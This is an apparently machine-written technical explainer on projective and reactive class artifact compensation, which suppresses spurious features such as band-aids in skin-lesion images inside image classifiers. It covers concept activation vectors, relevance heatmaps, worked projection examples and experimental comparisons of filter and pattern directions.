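# Suppressing artifacts at inference by projection: projective and reactive class artifact compensation

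## Artifacts, shortcuts and concept directions

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) corrects an image classifier that has learned to rely on a feature irrelevant to its task. It changes values the network computes while processing an image, but not the trained weights. Reactive class artifact compensation (R-ClArC) makes the same change only for images that meet a condition, such as a detector finding the irrelevant feature.

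The standard example comes from ISIC2019, a public dataset of skin-lesion photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, in which many pictures show a colourful band-aid next to the lesion. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) report in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that these band-aids occur in only one class, the benign melanocytic nevus, or common mole. A classifier trained on such data can lower its error by treating a band-aid as evidence against cancer. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) make a slightly weaker claim in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, that the band-aids occur "dominantly" beside benign lesions.

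The correlation comes from how the images were collected, not from the skin itself. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) traces the colourful patches to a study of moles in children, in which researchers placed them next to healthy lesions. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes the patches as colour calibration charts rather than band-aids, but reports the same imbalance. In its images from the ISIC archive, 46% of the 19,298 benign lesions had a patch beside them and none of the 2,506 malignant ones did.

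Nauta and colleagues also measured the effect on a classifier. They trained VGG16, a standard image network, and then pasted patches into 361 test images of malignant lesions without covering the lesions. The prediction flipped from malignant to benign for 69.5% of the images. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that the classifier catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. To check whether the patches had simply hidden useful skin, the researchers filled the same regions with artificial skin instead, and the large drops did not occur. Removing patches from benign images had a milder effect, flipping the prediction to malignant for 21.1% of them. The network had evidently learned something about lesions too, but a patch could override it.

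### Artifacts, shortcuts and backdoors

An artifact, in this literature, is a feature of the data that correlates with a class but should not influence the prediction. Rulers, watermarks and band-aids are typical. A model that relies on an artifact has learned a shortcut. This is also called the Clever Hans effect, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) complain that several research communities study this failure under different names and mostly cite only their own members.

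Whether a feature counts as an artifact depends on what the model is meant to do, and sometimes only a domain expert can tell. Pahde and colleagues point out that a watermark is plainly irrelevant, while a mark that a dermatologist drew on the skin has a medical meaning but does not cause the lesion to be malignant or benign. Some artifacts have no definite location in the image, such as the slight brightening that a scanner adds to every pixel.

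Shortcuts are hard to notice from accuracy alone, because the test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same correlation. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case in a classifier for PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 everyday photographs. The classifier recognised horses with excellent test accuracy, but it relied on a source tag that appeared in a corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

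Artifacts like these get into the data by accident, and the images that contain them have correct labels. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, an attacker adds a trigger pattern to training images of various classes and changes their labels to a target class, so that the trained model predicts that class whenever the trigger appears.

Anders and colleagues compared two ways of adding an artifact to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one copy of the data, they added a 3×3-pixel grey patch to a quarter of the airplane images. In another, they added it to 10% of all images and relabelled these as airplanes. They applied a detection method that scores each image by how far the model's internal representation of it departs from the class average, along the direction in which the class varies most. The method separated the relabelled images perfectly, with an area under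 the curve of 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing, but did barely better than guessing on the correctly labelled airplanes with patches.

A network probably has to weight a planted patch very heavily, because a frog relabelled as an airplane has nothing else to support its label. A real airplane with a patch still has wings, so naturally occurring artifacts tend to affect the model less and are harder to find. A correction that works against a planted backdoor may therefore fail against natural artifacts such as band-aids. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) tests its corrections on both kinds.

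### Activations and concept directions

A neural network passes an image through a chain of layers. A hidden layer is any layer between the input and the final output. For each image, it produces a list of numbers called the activation, written *a*. If the layer has *m* neurons, *a* is a vector of *m* numbers, or equivalently a point in *m*-dimensional space.

Choosing one hidden layer splits the network in two. The layers up to that point, the feature extractor, turn the image into *a*. The layers after it, the model head, turn *a* into a score for each class. In a plain chain of layers like this, the head's output depends on the image only through *a*. Changing *a* to roughly what it would have been without the band-aid therefore gives roughly the prediction the network would have made without it.

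Doing that requires knowing how *a* encodes the band-aid. Sometimes a single neuron responds almost only to band-aids, but several neurons often encode the same concept, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers more commonly assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) to find such directions. To find the direction for stripes, the paper's running example, one runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer. One then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to it, pointing towards the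 striped side. The concept need not be one of the network's own classes, and the example set can be small. Some experiments used 30 images from a search engine.

Kim and colleagues measured a network's sensitivities without trying to change them. They tested whether the score for "zebra" rises when the activation *a* moves a tiny step along the stripe direction *v*. The rate of change is a directional derivative, the dot product of *v* with the gradient of the zebra score with respect to *a*. The share of zebra images for which this derivative is positive indicates how consistently stripes raise the zebra score.

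Two of their cautions also apply to artifacts. Any two sets of images yield a direction, even if both are random, so they recomputed each CAV many times (typically 500) against fresh random images and kept only those that gave consistent results. A CAV also captures whatever its examples have in common. For example, when they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

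In the band-aid example, the two sets are images with and without a band-aid. If *v* has length 1, the dot product *v* · *a* gives the activation's position along the artifact direction, and images with band-aids should on average have higher values. P-ClArC replaces this value, for every image, with one typical of clean images. Anders and colleagues took *v* from the weights of a linear classifier (a filter CAV), as Kim and colleagues had done. Later researchers often prefer to estimate *v* from how activations vary with the artifact label (a pattern CAV).

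### Heatmaps and artifact relevance

Researchers in this field mostly check what a model relies on with heatmaps, which give every pixel a score for its contribution to a prediction. The usual technique is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the network's output for a class and works backwards, one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has relevance 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 7.5 and 2.5. With *c*ᵢⱼ for the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer, the relevance of neuron *i* is

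Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( cᵢⱼ / Σₖ cₖⱼ ) Rⱼ

where the inner sum runs over all the neurons that feed into *j*. In this basic form nothing is lost on the way, so the pixel scores add up to the output that LRP started from. Practical versions modify the rule from layer to layer, for example to favour positive contributions.

Artifact relevance is the share of this attribution that falls on the artifact's pixels. Bareeva and colleagues use it as one of their main measures. On ISIC2019 images with naturally occurring artifacts, their three uncorrected networks had an artifact relevance between 9.1% and 18.3%. Computing it requires knowing which pixels belong to the artifact, so it suits a band-aid but not a change in overall brightness. It also differs from accuracy, because a model can place a good deal of relevance on a band-aid and still classify the image correctly, since the band-aid indicates the correct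 class in this dataset.

### Finding and labelling the artifact images

P-ClArC needs a sample of images, each labelled by whether the artifact is present. People who already know what they are looking for can label the images by hand. Anders and colleagues did this for Adience, a dataset of faces, where a model trained to predict gender had learned to associate shirt collars with men. They picked out one set of male faces with collars and one without. Sometimes a simple rule can supply the labels instead. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, located the patches in ISIC images automatically by cutting each image into segments and selecting those whose colour differed strongly from typical skin, using a light skin tone as the standard.

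Artifacts that nobody has thought of are harder to find, and Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find them. SpRAy computes an LRP heatmap for each image of a class, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. A person then inspects the groups. Because SpRAy clusters heatmaps rather than images, it groups images by how the model reached its classification. For the horse classifier it produced four groups: one focused on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, in upright and in wide pictures. The researchers also used SpRAy to discover that a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding at the image borders, which they had missed when they inspected heatmaps by eye.

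SpRAy finds candidate artifacts, which a person then has to judge. When Anders and colleagues applied an extended version to the "swimming trunks" class of ImageNet, a very large photograph collection, the two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the third contained the artifact, bare male upper bodies. Clustering pixel heatmaps also works best when the artifact appears in the same part of each image. In a melanoma classifier that Pahde and colleagues studied, it isolated the black circle that a microscope leaves around a picture, but images with rulers formed a cluster only when the researchers used relevance scores from a hidden layer instead. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy works poorly on complex features and very small groups of images, but they know of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

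A rough CAV can reduce the work of labeling artifacts. Pahde and colleagues fit one to a few known artifact images, rank the remaining images by *v* · *a*, and have people inspect those with the highest values. Some of the top-ranked images with no artifact label contained rulers or pacemakers. One can then correct the labels and fit the CAV again. Correcting the labels matters because they determine both the artifact direction and the average of the clean images, and an error in either affects every corrected prediction.

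### Why correct a model at inference

The obvious remedy, deleting the affected images and retraining, would discard nearly half of the benign lesions in the ISIC images that Nauta and colleagues collected, along with anything else a model could learn from those images. Retraining also requires the full training set and a lot of computation. Bareeva and colleagues add that it can increase the model's reliance on other, unlabelled shortcuts. Pahde and colleagues consider full retraining often infeasible when people keep finding new artifacts during development.

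Correcting the model at inference avoids most of this. The user runs the labelled images through the existing network, computes a direction and an average from their activations, and inserts a fixed operation between the chosen layer and the model head. The weights do not change, and nobody has to mark the artifact's pixels. The method does require access to the network's internals, so outside users cannot apply it to a model available only through a web service. A more basic limitation is that P-ClArC, as Anders and colleagues describe it, suppresses an artifact rather than unlearning it, because the network cannot learn better features in its place, as it can with methods that retrain.

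Anders and colleagues introduced class artifact compensation in work first posted as a preprint in December 2019 and published in *Information Fusion* in 2022. It comprises two methods, P-ClArC and an augmentative version that continues training after spreading the artifact across classes. Bareeva and colleagues proposed R-ClArC in 2024 because P-ClArC applies its projection to every image, which alters images without the artifact and can damage features the model legitimately needs. R-ClArC first applies a rule, the reactive condition, to decide which artifacts, if any, to suppress in a given image. If no artifact meets the condition, the activation passes to the model head unchanged.

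## The projection and what it does to a prediction

P-ClArC moves the activation *a* to the closest point that has the same value along the artifact direction *v* as the clean reference *z*. Bareeva and colleagues derive the formula from this requirement. Here *v* has length 1, and *z* is the mean activation of images without the artifact.

To find that point, split the change to *a* into a step along *v* and a step perpendicular to it. A perpendicular step has no effect on the value along *v* and only makes the change larger, so the smallest change is a step along *v* alone. Its length must be the gap between the image's value and the clean one, *v* · *a* − *v* · *z*. Subtracting this step gives the P-ClArC formula:

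h(a) = a − (v · a − v · z) v = a − v vᵀ(a − z)

In the second form, vᵀ is *v* written as a row, so vᵀ(a − z) is the dot product of *v* with *a* − *z*.

Anders and colleagues write the same operation as (I − v vᵀ)a + v vᵀz, where I is the identity matrix. The first term removes the component of *a* along *v*, and the second replaces it with the clean value. Later in the paper, they print a minus sign before the second term. That would set every image's component along *v* to −*v* · *z*, so the plus sign is correct. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) describe the operation as adding a multiple of *v* whose size depends on the image, which is equivalent.

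The formula holds only if *v* has length 1. For any other length, one has to divide the correction by *v* · *v*. Otherwise, a vector twice as long would subtract four times the correct amount. The reference *z* affects the result only through the number *v* · *z*.

### The two assumptions

Bareeva and colleagues name two assumptions behind the method. The first is that adding the artifact to an image raises the image's activation along *v*. If it does, lowering that activation again undoes at least part of the artifact's effect.

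The second condition is that the network encodes all other concepts in directions orthogonal (perpendicular) to *v*. A lesion's colour or outline would then not affect the value along *v*. All clean images would have nearly the same value, close to *v* · *z*, so the projection would barely change their activations. Anders and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and Bareeva and colleagues say the conditions rarely hold in practice.

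The projection lowers a high value along *v* to the reference, whatever caused it. If dark, irregular lesions also raise this value, the projection removes that information along with the band-aid signal. It also raises a clean image's value to the reference if that value is unusually low.

### A worked example

Suppose the chosen layer has only two neurons, the artifact direction is *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and the clean reference is *z* = (1, 2). The clean value along *v* is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

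A photograph with a band-aid produces the activation *a* = (4, 5), whose value along *v* is 2.4 + 4 = 6.4. The excess over 2.2 is 4.2. Subtracting 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36) from *a* leaves (1.48, 1.64), whose value along *v* is 2.2.

Suppose the model head computes a weighted sum with weights (1, 1) and bias −5, and a positive score means "mole". Before the correction, the score is 4 + 5 − 5 = 4. Removing the band-aid's contribution lowers it to 1.48 + 1.64 − 5 = −1.88, so the network no longer classifies the lesion as a mole.

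Suppose a clean photograph, with no band-aid in it, has the activation (3, 4). Its value along *v* is 5, well above the reference, for a legitimate reason such as the lesion's colour. The projection subtracts 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (1.32, 1.76). The score drops by 3.92, from 2 to −1.92, so this prediction flips as well.

### How the score changes with a linear head

With a linear head, one can work out the change in the score without computing the new activation. If the head has weights *w* and bias *b*, the score is *w* · *a* + *b*. The projection subtracts (*v* · *a* − *v* · *z*) *v* from *a*, so the score changes by

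Δs = −(w · v)(v · a − v · z)

The first factor measures how strongly the head relies on the artifact direction, and the second measures how far the image is from the clean reference. In the example, *w* · *v* is 1.4. The band-aid photograph is 4.2 above the reference and loses 5.88 points, while the clean one is 2.8 above it and loses 3.92. If a head does not use *v*, then *w* · *v* = 0 and the projection leaves its scores unchanged.

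The formula also describes how errors spread over a set of clean images. If *z* is the mean of those images, their distances from the reference average to zero, and so do the score changes. Individual scores still change, with a standard deviation of |*w* · *v*| times the standard deviation of the clean images along *v*, so many predictions can change even when the average score does not. Images of another class may also have a different average along *v*, in which case their scores shift in one direction on average.

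Most classifiers compute one score per class, each with its own weights, from the same activation, so the projection changes all the scores at once. If *w* · *v* is 1.4 for "mole" and −0.5 for another class, the projection lowers the band-aid photograph's "mole" score by 5.88 and raises its score for the other class by 2.1. Dreyer and colleagues count this as a drawback of editing activations, since one cannot suppress a feature for the class where it is an artifact and keep it for a class where it is legitimate evidence. The prediction depends on the differences between class scores, so if every class had the same *w* · *v*, the correction would not change the ranking.

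### Folding the projection into the weights

Anders and colleagues also show that one can get the same scores by editing the head instead of the activation. Putting h(*a*) into *w* · *a* + *b* and collecting terms gives new weights and a new bias:

w′ = w − (w · v) v

b′ = b + (w · v)(v · z)

In the example, *w*′ = (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12), and *b*′ = −5 + 1.4 × 2.2 = −1.92. With these values, the original activation (4, 5) scores 0.64 − 0.60 − 1.92 = −1.88, the same as before.

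The second weight has changed sign because the projection adjusts both neurons. Raising the second neuron by 1 also raises the value along *v* by 0.8, which the projection then removes. This leaves the first neuron 0.48 lower and the second only 0.36 higher, a net decrease of 0.12. The new weights are perpendicular to *v*, so the score no longer depends on the value along *v*.

In a deeper network, this works whenever the operation right after the projection is linear apart from a bias, as a fully connected layer is. The same algebra applies to each of that layer's neurons, and the corrected network needs exactly as much computation as the original. If the next step is nonlinear, such as a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), one can't move the projection past it, but may still be able to fold the projection into a linear layer just before the projection. In networks with skip connections,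 a layer's output goes to several places, and each needs the correction.

Keeping the projection as a separate step adds little computation, about 1,000 multiplications per image for a layer with 512 neurons. A separate step is also easier to remove than one built into the weights, and it is necessary when the correction applies only to some images.

### Nonlinear heads

With a nonlinear head, a small correction changes the score by roughly (*v* · *z* − *v* · *a*) times the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues used to measure sensitivity. A larger correction requires averaging that derivative over the path from *a* to h(*a*).

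For every head, adding any multiple of *v* to *a* leaves the corrected prediction unchanged. But the artifact may move the activation in a slightly different direction from *v*. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the projection removes the part of the artifact's shift along *v* and leaves a perpendicular remainder with 60% of the original length, which can still affect the head's prediction.

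The projection can also produce activations that the layer never would, such as negative values after a ReLU. In the example, it moves an image at (0.5, 5), whose value along *v* is 4.3, to (−0.76, 3.32). This is not a problem for a linear head, but a deep head was not trained on negative values from the first neuron, so its response is hard to predict.

### Choosing the clean reference

Anders and colleagues illustrate the choice of reference with logistic regression, a classifier with a straight boundary, on points in a plane. Classes A and B differ only in height. When the data are clean, the trained boundary is horizontal and lies midway between them. The researchers then add an artifact that moves some of the class A points to the right. The new boundary tilts because being far to the right is now evidence for class A.

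Here *v* points to the right, and the projection moves every point horizontally onto the vertical line through the reference *z*. The old, tilted boundary then classifies the moved points. Points above the height where it crosses the vertical line end up in one class, and points below in the other. For the original points, the corrected boundary is therefore horizontal again, at a height determined by *z*.

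To illustrate the size of the effect with made-up numbers, suppose class A has an average height of 1 and class B has an average height of −1. The average horizontal position is 1 for clean points in both classes and 5 for points with the artifact. Half of class A has the artifact. The trained score is height + 0.2 × horizontal position − 0.6, and a positive score means class A.

| Reference | Position after projection | Height of corrected boundary | Change in average clean score |
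|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of clean images in class A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Mean of all images in class A | 3 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Anders and colleagues normally use the mean of the clean images, which keeps the scores of clean images as they were. However, this leaves the decision boundary somewhat closer to class A than to class B. The original classifier could place the boundary there because the artifact raised the class A scores of many images in that class, and the projection removes this contribution.

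They suggest using the mean of all images in class A instead, which moves the boundary back towards the middle. How far it moves depends on how common the artifact is. In this example, the boundary lands exactly in the middle because half of class A has the artifact. If only 5% did, it would move only from 0.4 to 0.36, and if 90% did, it would overshoot to −0.32. Using this mean also changes the scores of clean images, so it is better to treat and test it as an adjustment of the decision threshold.

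Zero is the simplest reference because it deletes the component along *v*, but it has no special meaning in most hidden layers. In the two-neuron example, the average clean activation (1, 2) has a score of −2, and a zero reference would lower it to −5.08 even though there is no artifact to remove. A related method, iterative nullspace projection, deletes directions this way, one after another, until no further direction reveals the concept. SpuFix, which Pahde and colleagues also list among the alternatives, uses zero only as an upper limit. It sets positive values along a spurious direction to zero and leaves negative ones unchanged, so it never pushes an image towards the artifact.

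One can average over the clean images of either the affected class or all classes. The choice would make no difference if the second assumption held exactly, because both averages would have the same value along *v*. When they differ, some legitimate feature that varies between the classes also varies along *v*. Anders and colleagues use the affected class in their ImageNet experiments. This keeps the average score of that class's clean images steady, at least with a linear head, but it moves the clean images of every other class towards the affected class's value.

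### Suppressing several artifacts at once

A dataset may contain band-aids, skin markers and reflections, each with its own direction. Bareeva and colleagues put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix *V* and look for the smallest change to *a* that gives it the clean value along all of them. The change must now be a combination of the columns, *Vc*, where *c* lists how much of each direction to subtract. Requiring the clean value along every column means that VᵀVc = Vᵀ(a − z). Solving for *c* gives

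h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z)

The matrix VᵀV contains the dot products between the directions. If the directions all have length 1 and are perpendicular, VᵀV is the identity matrix, and the formula subtracts each artifact's excess separately. If the directions overlap, the inverse corrects for counting the overlap twice.

Adding a second artifact with the direction (1, 0) to the example with *z* = (1, 2) and *a* = (4, 5) shows why it is needed. The clean values are 1 along (1, 0) and 2.2 along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting along (1, 0) first gives (1, 5), and then projecting along (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.44, 3.08). The second step changes the value along (1, 0) from the correct 1 to −0.44. The opposite order gives (1, 1.64), where the value along (0.6, 0.8) is 1.912 instead of 2.2. The result depends on the order, and neither order suppresses both artifacts correctly.

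The joint formula multiplies the two excesses, 3 and 4.2, by the inverse of VᵀV to get the amounts 0.75 and 3.75. Subtracting 0.75 × (1, 0) + 3.75 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 3) from the activation gives (1, 2), which has the clean value along both directions. This result equals the clean reference because the two directions span the plane. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, correcting along two directions would leave most of the activation unchanged.

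To suppress several artifacts together, Bareeva and colleagues compute the reference as an average over images that contain none of them. Excluding only images with band-aids would not be enough, because some of the remaining images have skin markers. Suppressing more artifacts together leaves fewer images to average.

Nearly parallel directions cause a different problem, because the joint projection removes every linear combination of them, including their difference, which may have little to do with either artifact. If two directions are exactly parallel, VᵀV has no inverse, so one of them must be dropped.

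Bareeva and colleagues use a three-dimensional toy example to show what this removal can do. Clean images of Class 1 are centred on (0, 8, 0), and clean images of Class 2 on (6, 1, 1). Two artifacts occur in Class 1, one centred on (1, 8, 8) and the other on (1, 1, 8). The second artifact lowers the second coordinate from 8 to 1, which is also its value at the centre of Class 2. If the artifact directions run from the clean centre of Class 1 to each artifact centre, and that clean centre is the reference, the joint projection moves the centre of Class 2 to about (5.8, 8, −0.7), so the two clean centres no longer differ in the second coordinate. When the researchers applied P-ClArC to their toy data, a significant number of Class 2 points crossed the decision boundary and were misclassified.

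### Convolutional feature maps

A convolutional layer's activation is a grid of numbers for each channel, rather than the single list described so far. A channel is one learned filter applied across the image. For an input of standard size, the last convolutional layer of ResNet18, a common image network, has 512 channels on a 7×7 grid, or 25,088 numbers.

One option is to join all of these into a single long vector. DetoxAI, a Python library for debiasing neural networks, does this. Its documentation credits the code that estimates the directions to the repository that Dreyer and colleagues published. At the chosen layer, DetoxAI flattens the feature map, subtracts v vᵀ(a − z), and restores the original shape before the network continues. A strength setting, 1 by default, scales the correction. Setting it to 0.5 moves the value along *v* only halfway to the reference.

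A flattened direction has a separate weight for every channel at every position. This suits a timestamp that is always in the same corner, but a band-aid can be anywhere. Pahde and colleagues instead reduce each channel to its maximum over the grid before estimating the direction. The result has one number per channel and does not depend on where the artifact is.

A pooled direction like this cannot be subtracted directly from a grid, so the correction has to be spread over the positions. The simplest way is to compute the correction for the pooled activation and subtract each channel's correction from that channel at every position. Each channel's maximum then falls by exactly that amount, so the pooled activation has the clean value along *v*. However, this also changes the activations in parts of the image without a band-aid.

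The alternative is to project each position separately, which changes a position only as far as its own value differs from the reference. The reference must then be an average over single positions, because an average of maxima would be too high for most of the image and would push ordinary skin towards the artifact. Projecting each position separately is a small convolution, so it can be folded into a following convolutional layer, but the constant term needs care at borders where the network pads the grid with zeros.

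The DetoxAI code builds the full matrix *v vᵀ*. When *v* has 25,088 entries, the matrix has about 630 million and takes up 2.5 gigabytes in single precision. Computing the dot product with *v* first and then multiplying it by *v* gives the same result with almost no memory. The code also excludes the correction from gradient calculations, so gradients through the corrected layer are computed as if the correction were a constant. As a result, a gradient-based test can still show sensitivity to *v* when the prediction no longer depends on it.

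### The procedure

Anders and colleagues and Bareeva and colleagues both give P-ClArC as an algorithm. With the details above filled in, the steps are as follows.

1. Choose a hidden layer and keep all the network's weights fixed.
2. Run the labelled images through the network up to that layer and store their activations, either flattened or pooled.
3. Estimate the artifact direction *v* from the activations and the labels, and divide it by its length. For several artifacts, estimate one direction each and collect them in *V*.
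4. Average the activations of the clean images to get *z*, and store *v* · *z*. For several artifacts, use only images that contain none of them.
5. Insert the projection between the chosen layer and the model head. For each new image, compute *v* · *a*, subtract (*v* · *a* − *v* · *z*) *v* from the activation, and pass the result to the head. For several artifacts, use the joint formula.
6. If the next operation is linear and the correction is meant to be permanent, fold it into that operation's weights and bias, and confirm on a few images that the scores are the same as with the separate step.

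## Estimating the artifact direction

P-ClArC removes only the component along *v*, so its correction can be no better than the estimate of *v*. Of the two common estimates, filter CAVs are usually better for detecting the artifact and pattern CAVs for removing it.

### Filter and pattern CAVs

For a filter CAV, each image gets a label *t*, which is +1 with the artifact and −1 without. One then looks for weights *w* and a bias *b* such that the sign of *w* · *a* + *b* matches the label. Most researchers use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which minimises

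average of max(0, 1 − t(w · a + b)) + λ‖w‖

The first part is zero for an image far enough on the correct side of the boundary, and it grows as the image moves towards the wrong side. The second part penalises long weight vectors, which favours a wide margin, and λ sets the balance between the two parts. Dividing *w* by its length gives the filter CAV. Logistic, ridge and lasso regression use other penalties but also produce a filter.

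Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues proposed the pattern CAV in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022), borrowing the idea from brain imaging. They reverse the regression. A filter predicts the label from all the neurons together, whereas the pattern CAV predicts each neuron's activation from the label. The slopes of these regressions form the vector

v = cov(a, t) / var(t)

For yes/no labels, this is the difference between two means. Let *t* be 1 with the artifact and 0 without, let *p* be the share of images with the artifact, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the mean activations with and without it. Then

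cov(a, t) = pμ₊ − p(pμ₊ + (1 − p)μ₋) = p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋)

The variance of the label is also *p*(1 − *p*), so dividing by it leaves μ₊ − μ₋. Labels of +1 and −1 give a vector half as long, but scaling to length 1 removes this difference. Unlike the SVM, which has λ, this method has no settings to tune. If the clean reference *z* is the mean activation of the same clean images, P-ClArC moves the average artifact activation μ₊ exactly onto μ₋.

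### Detecting an artifact and removing it

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how far apart the two directions can be. Suppose a band-aid adds (1, 0) to the activation, and an unrelated feature, such as how dark the lesion is, moves it back and forth along (1, 1). An image's activation is then

a = t(1, 0) + s(1, 1)

where *t* is 1 with a band-aid and 0 without, and *s* measures darkness. Suppose *s* averages zero in both groups, so the clean reference is (0, 0).

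The clean images lie on a diagonal line, and the band-aid images lie on a parallel line to its right. If darkness varies widely, the classifier with the widest margin between these lines has the direction (1, −1)/√2. Darkness cancels out along this direction and the value is *t*/√2, so the filter detects every band-aid. The second neuron has a weight only because subtracting it removes the darkness from the first neuron, and by itself it carries no information about band-aids.

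The difference of means is (1, 0), the direction in which a band-aid actually moves the activation. It is a worse detector, because the value along it is *t* + *s* and a dark lesion can look like a band-aid. But suppose the model head has weights (1, 1):

| Projection | Activation afterwards | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (t + s, s) | t + 2s |
| Along the filter | (t/2 + s, t/2 + s) | t + 2s |
| Along the pattern | (0, s) | s |

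The filter is perpendicular to the head's weights, so projecting along it removes none of the band-aid's effect. Projecting along the pattern removes the whole effect, but also half of the contribution from darkness.

Pahde and colleagues prove a more general result for an artifact that adds (1, 0). They give both neurons independent noise with variance σ², and add further noise with variance 1 along (sin τ, cos τ). All weight vectors of the form (1, w₂) respond equally to the artifact. The one least affected by noise has

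w₂ = −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)

Logistic regression and SVMs tend to learn this vector rather than the true direction (1, 0). At τ = 45°, w₂ is −0.5 when σ² = 0.5 and approaches −1 as σ² approaches zero, which is the band-aid example. The filter matches the artifact's direction only if the additional noise is exactly parallel or perpendicular to that direction.

Differences in scale between neurons also affect filters. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 1,000 also multiplies the artifact's shift in that neuron, and the neuron's entry in the pattern CAV, by 1,000. The neuron's weight in an unpenalised logistic regression becomes 1,000 times smaller, because the smaller weight now has the same effect on the classifier's output as the original weight did before. Rescaling the neurons first reduces this problem, but researchers often skip that step.

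### How much of the artifact remains

Let *d* be the shift that the artifact causes in one image, meaning the activation with it minus the activation without it. The projection removes the part of *d* along *v* and leaves

r = d − (v · d)v

If *c* is the cosine of the angle between *v* and *d*, then *v* · *d* = c‖d‖. By Pythagoras, ‖r‖² = ‖d‖² − c²‖d‖², so the fraction of the shift's length that remains is

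‖r‖ / ‖d‖ = √(1 − c²)

The remaining length falls slowly as alignment improves. A cosine of 0.5 leaves 87% of the length, and reducing it to 10% requires a cosine of 0.995. The sign of the cosine doesn't matter, because *v* and −*v* give the same projection.

Bareeva and colleagues measured these cosines with pairs of images that differ only in the artifact. They computed *d* for each pair and averaged the cosines between *d* and the CAV. One artifact was a green box they planted as a backdoor in FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of rendered birds. Another was the bright reflection of a lamp in some ISIC2019 images. The results below are for ResNet18, with CAVs estimated from such pairs.

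| Artifact | CAV | Average cosine | Length remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | Pattern | 0.824 | 57% |
| Green box | Filter | 0.101 | 99% |
| Reflection | Pattern | 0.617 | 79% |
| Reflection | Filter | 0.343 | 94% |

The last column applies the formula to the average cosine. Cosines vary between images, so the true average remainder may be somewhat smaller, but not larger. Projecting along the filter leaves the green box's shift almost intact, and projecting along the pattern CAV still leaves more than half of it.

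The effect of the remainder *r* on the model head's output matters more than its length. With a linear head with weights *w*, the artifact's remaining effect on the score is *w* · *r*. In the band-aid example, the filter has a cosine of 0.707 with the artifact's shift, so the projection shortens the shift by 29% but doesn't reduce its effect on the score. If the head's weights were (1, 2), the same projection would increase that effect from 1 to 1.5.

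A long remainder can also be harmless if the head barely uses the directions it lies in. This is one reason the pattern CAV can work better than its cosines would lead us to expect. When the pattern CAV is computed from pairs of images, it has the same direction as the average shift, so the remainders of the individual images average to zero. With a linear head, the artifact then has no average effect on the score, though it still raises some scores and lowers others. A filter generally leaves an average remainder, which can push the scores of most images the same way.

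### Experiments on alignment and correction

Pahde and colleagues tested alignment on three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept themselves:

- In ISIC2019, they put a timestamp on 1% of the melanoma images.
- In a collection of 12,611 X-rays of children's hands, sorted into five age groups, they brightened 20% of the images in one group.
- In a version of FunnyBirds with ten classes, one part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each class. To remove the concept, they replaced that part with a random alternative.

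The researchers trained VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 on each dataset. At every convolutional layer of VGG16, on all three datasets, the pattern CAV was better aligned with the true shifts than an SVM filter, although the filter separated the two groups of images better. Rescaling the neurons improved the filters, but the pattern CAVs were still better aligned. For the timestamp, the neurons with the largest weights in the pattern CAV were ones that respond to timestamps, while those in the filter included unrelated neurons.

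They then used the directions to correct the models with right reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) rather than projection. RR-ClArC continues training with a penalty on the squared directional derivative along *v*, so the head learns to respond less to changes in that direction. The table gives the results for VGG16 with the timestamp. For the third column, every test image had a timestamp.

| Direction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with timestamps | Artifact relevance |
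|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82% | 28% | 62% |
| SVM filter | 81% | 36% | 55% |
| Logistic regression filter | 82% | 37% | 54% |
| Pattern | 80% | 69% | 26% |

The advantage was smaller or absent in other experiments. For ResNet18, the pattern CAV raised accuracy with timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with 60% for the best filter, but lowered clean accuracy from 84% to 76%. On the brightened X-rays, ResNet18 did better with a logistic regression filter (74%) than with the pattern CAV (67%). Pahde and colleagues suggest that other relevant signals may have correlated with the artifact direction in that case.

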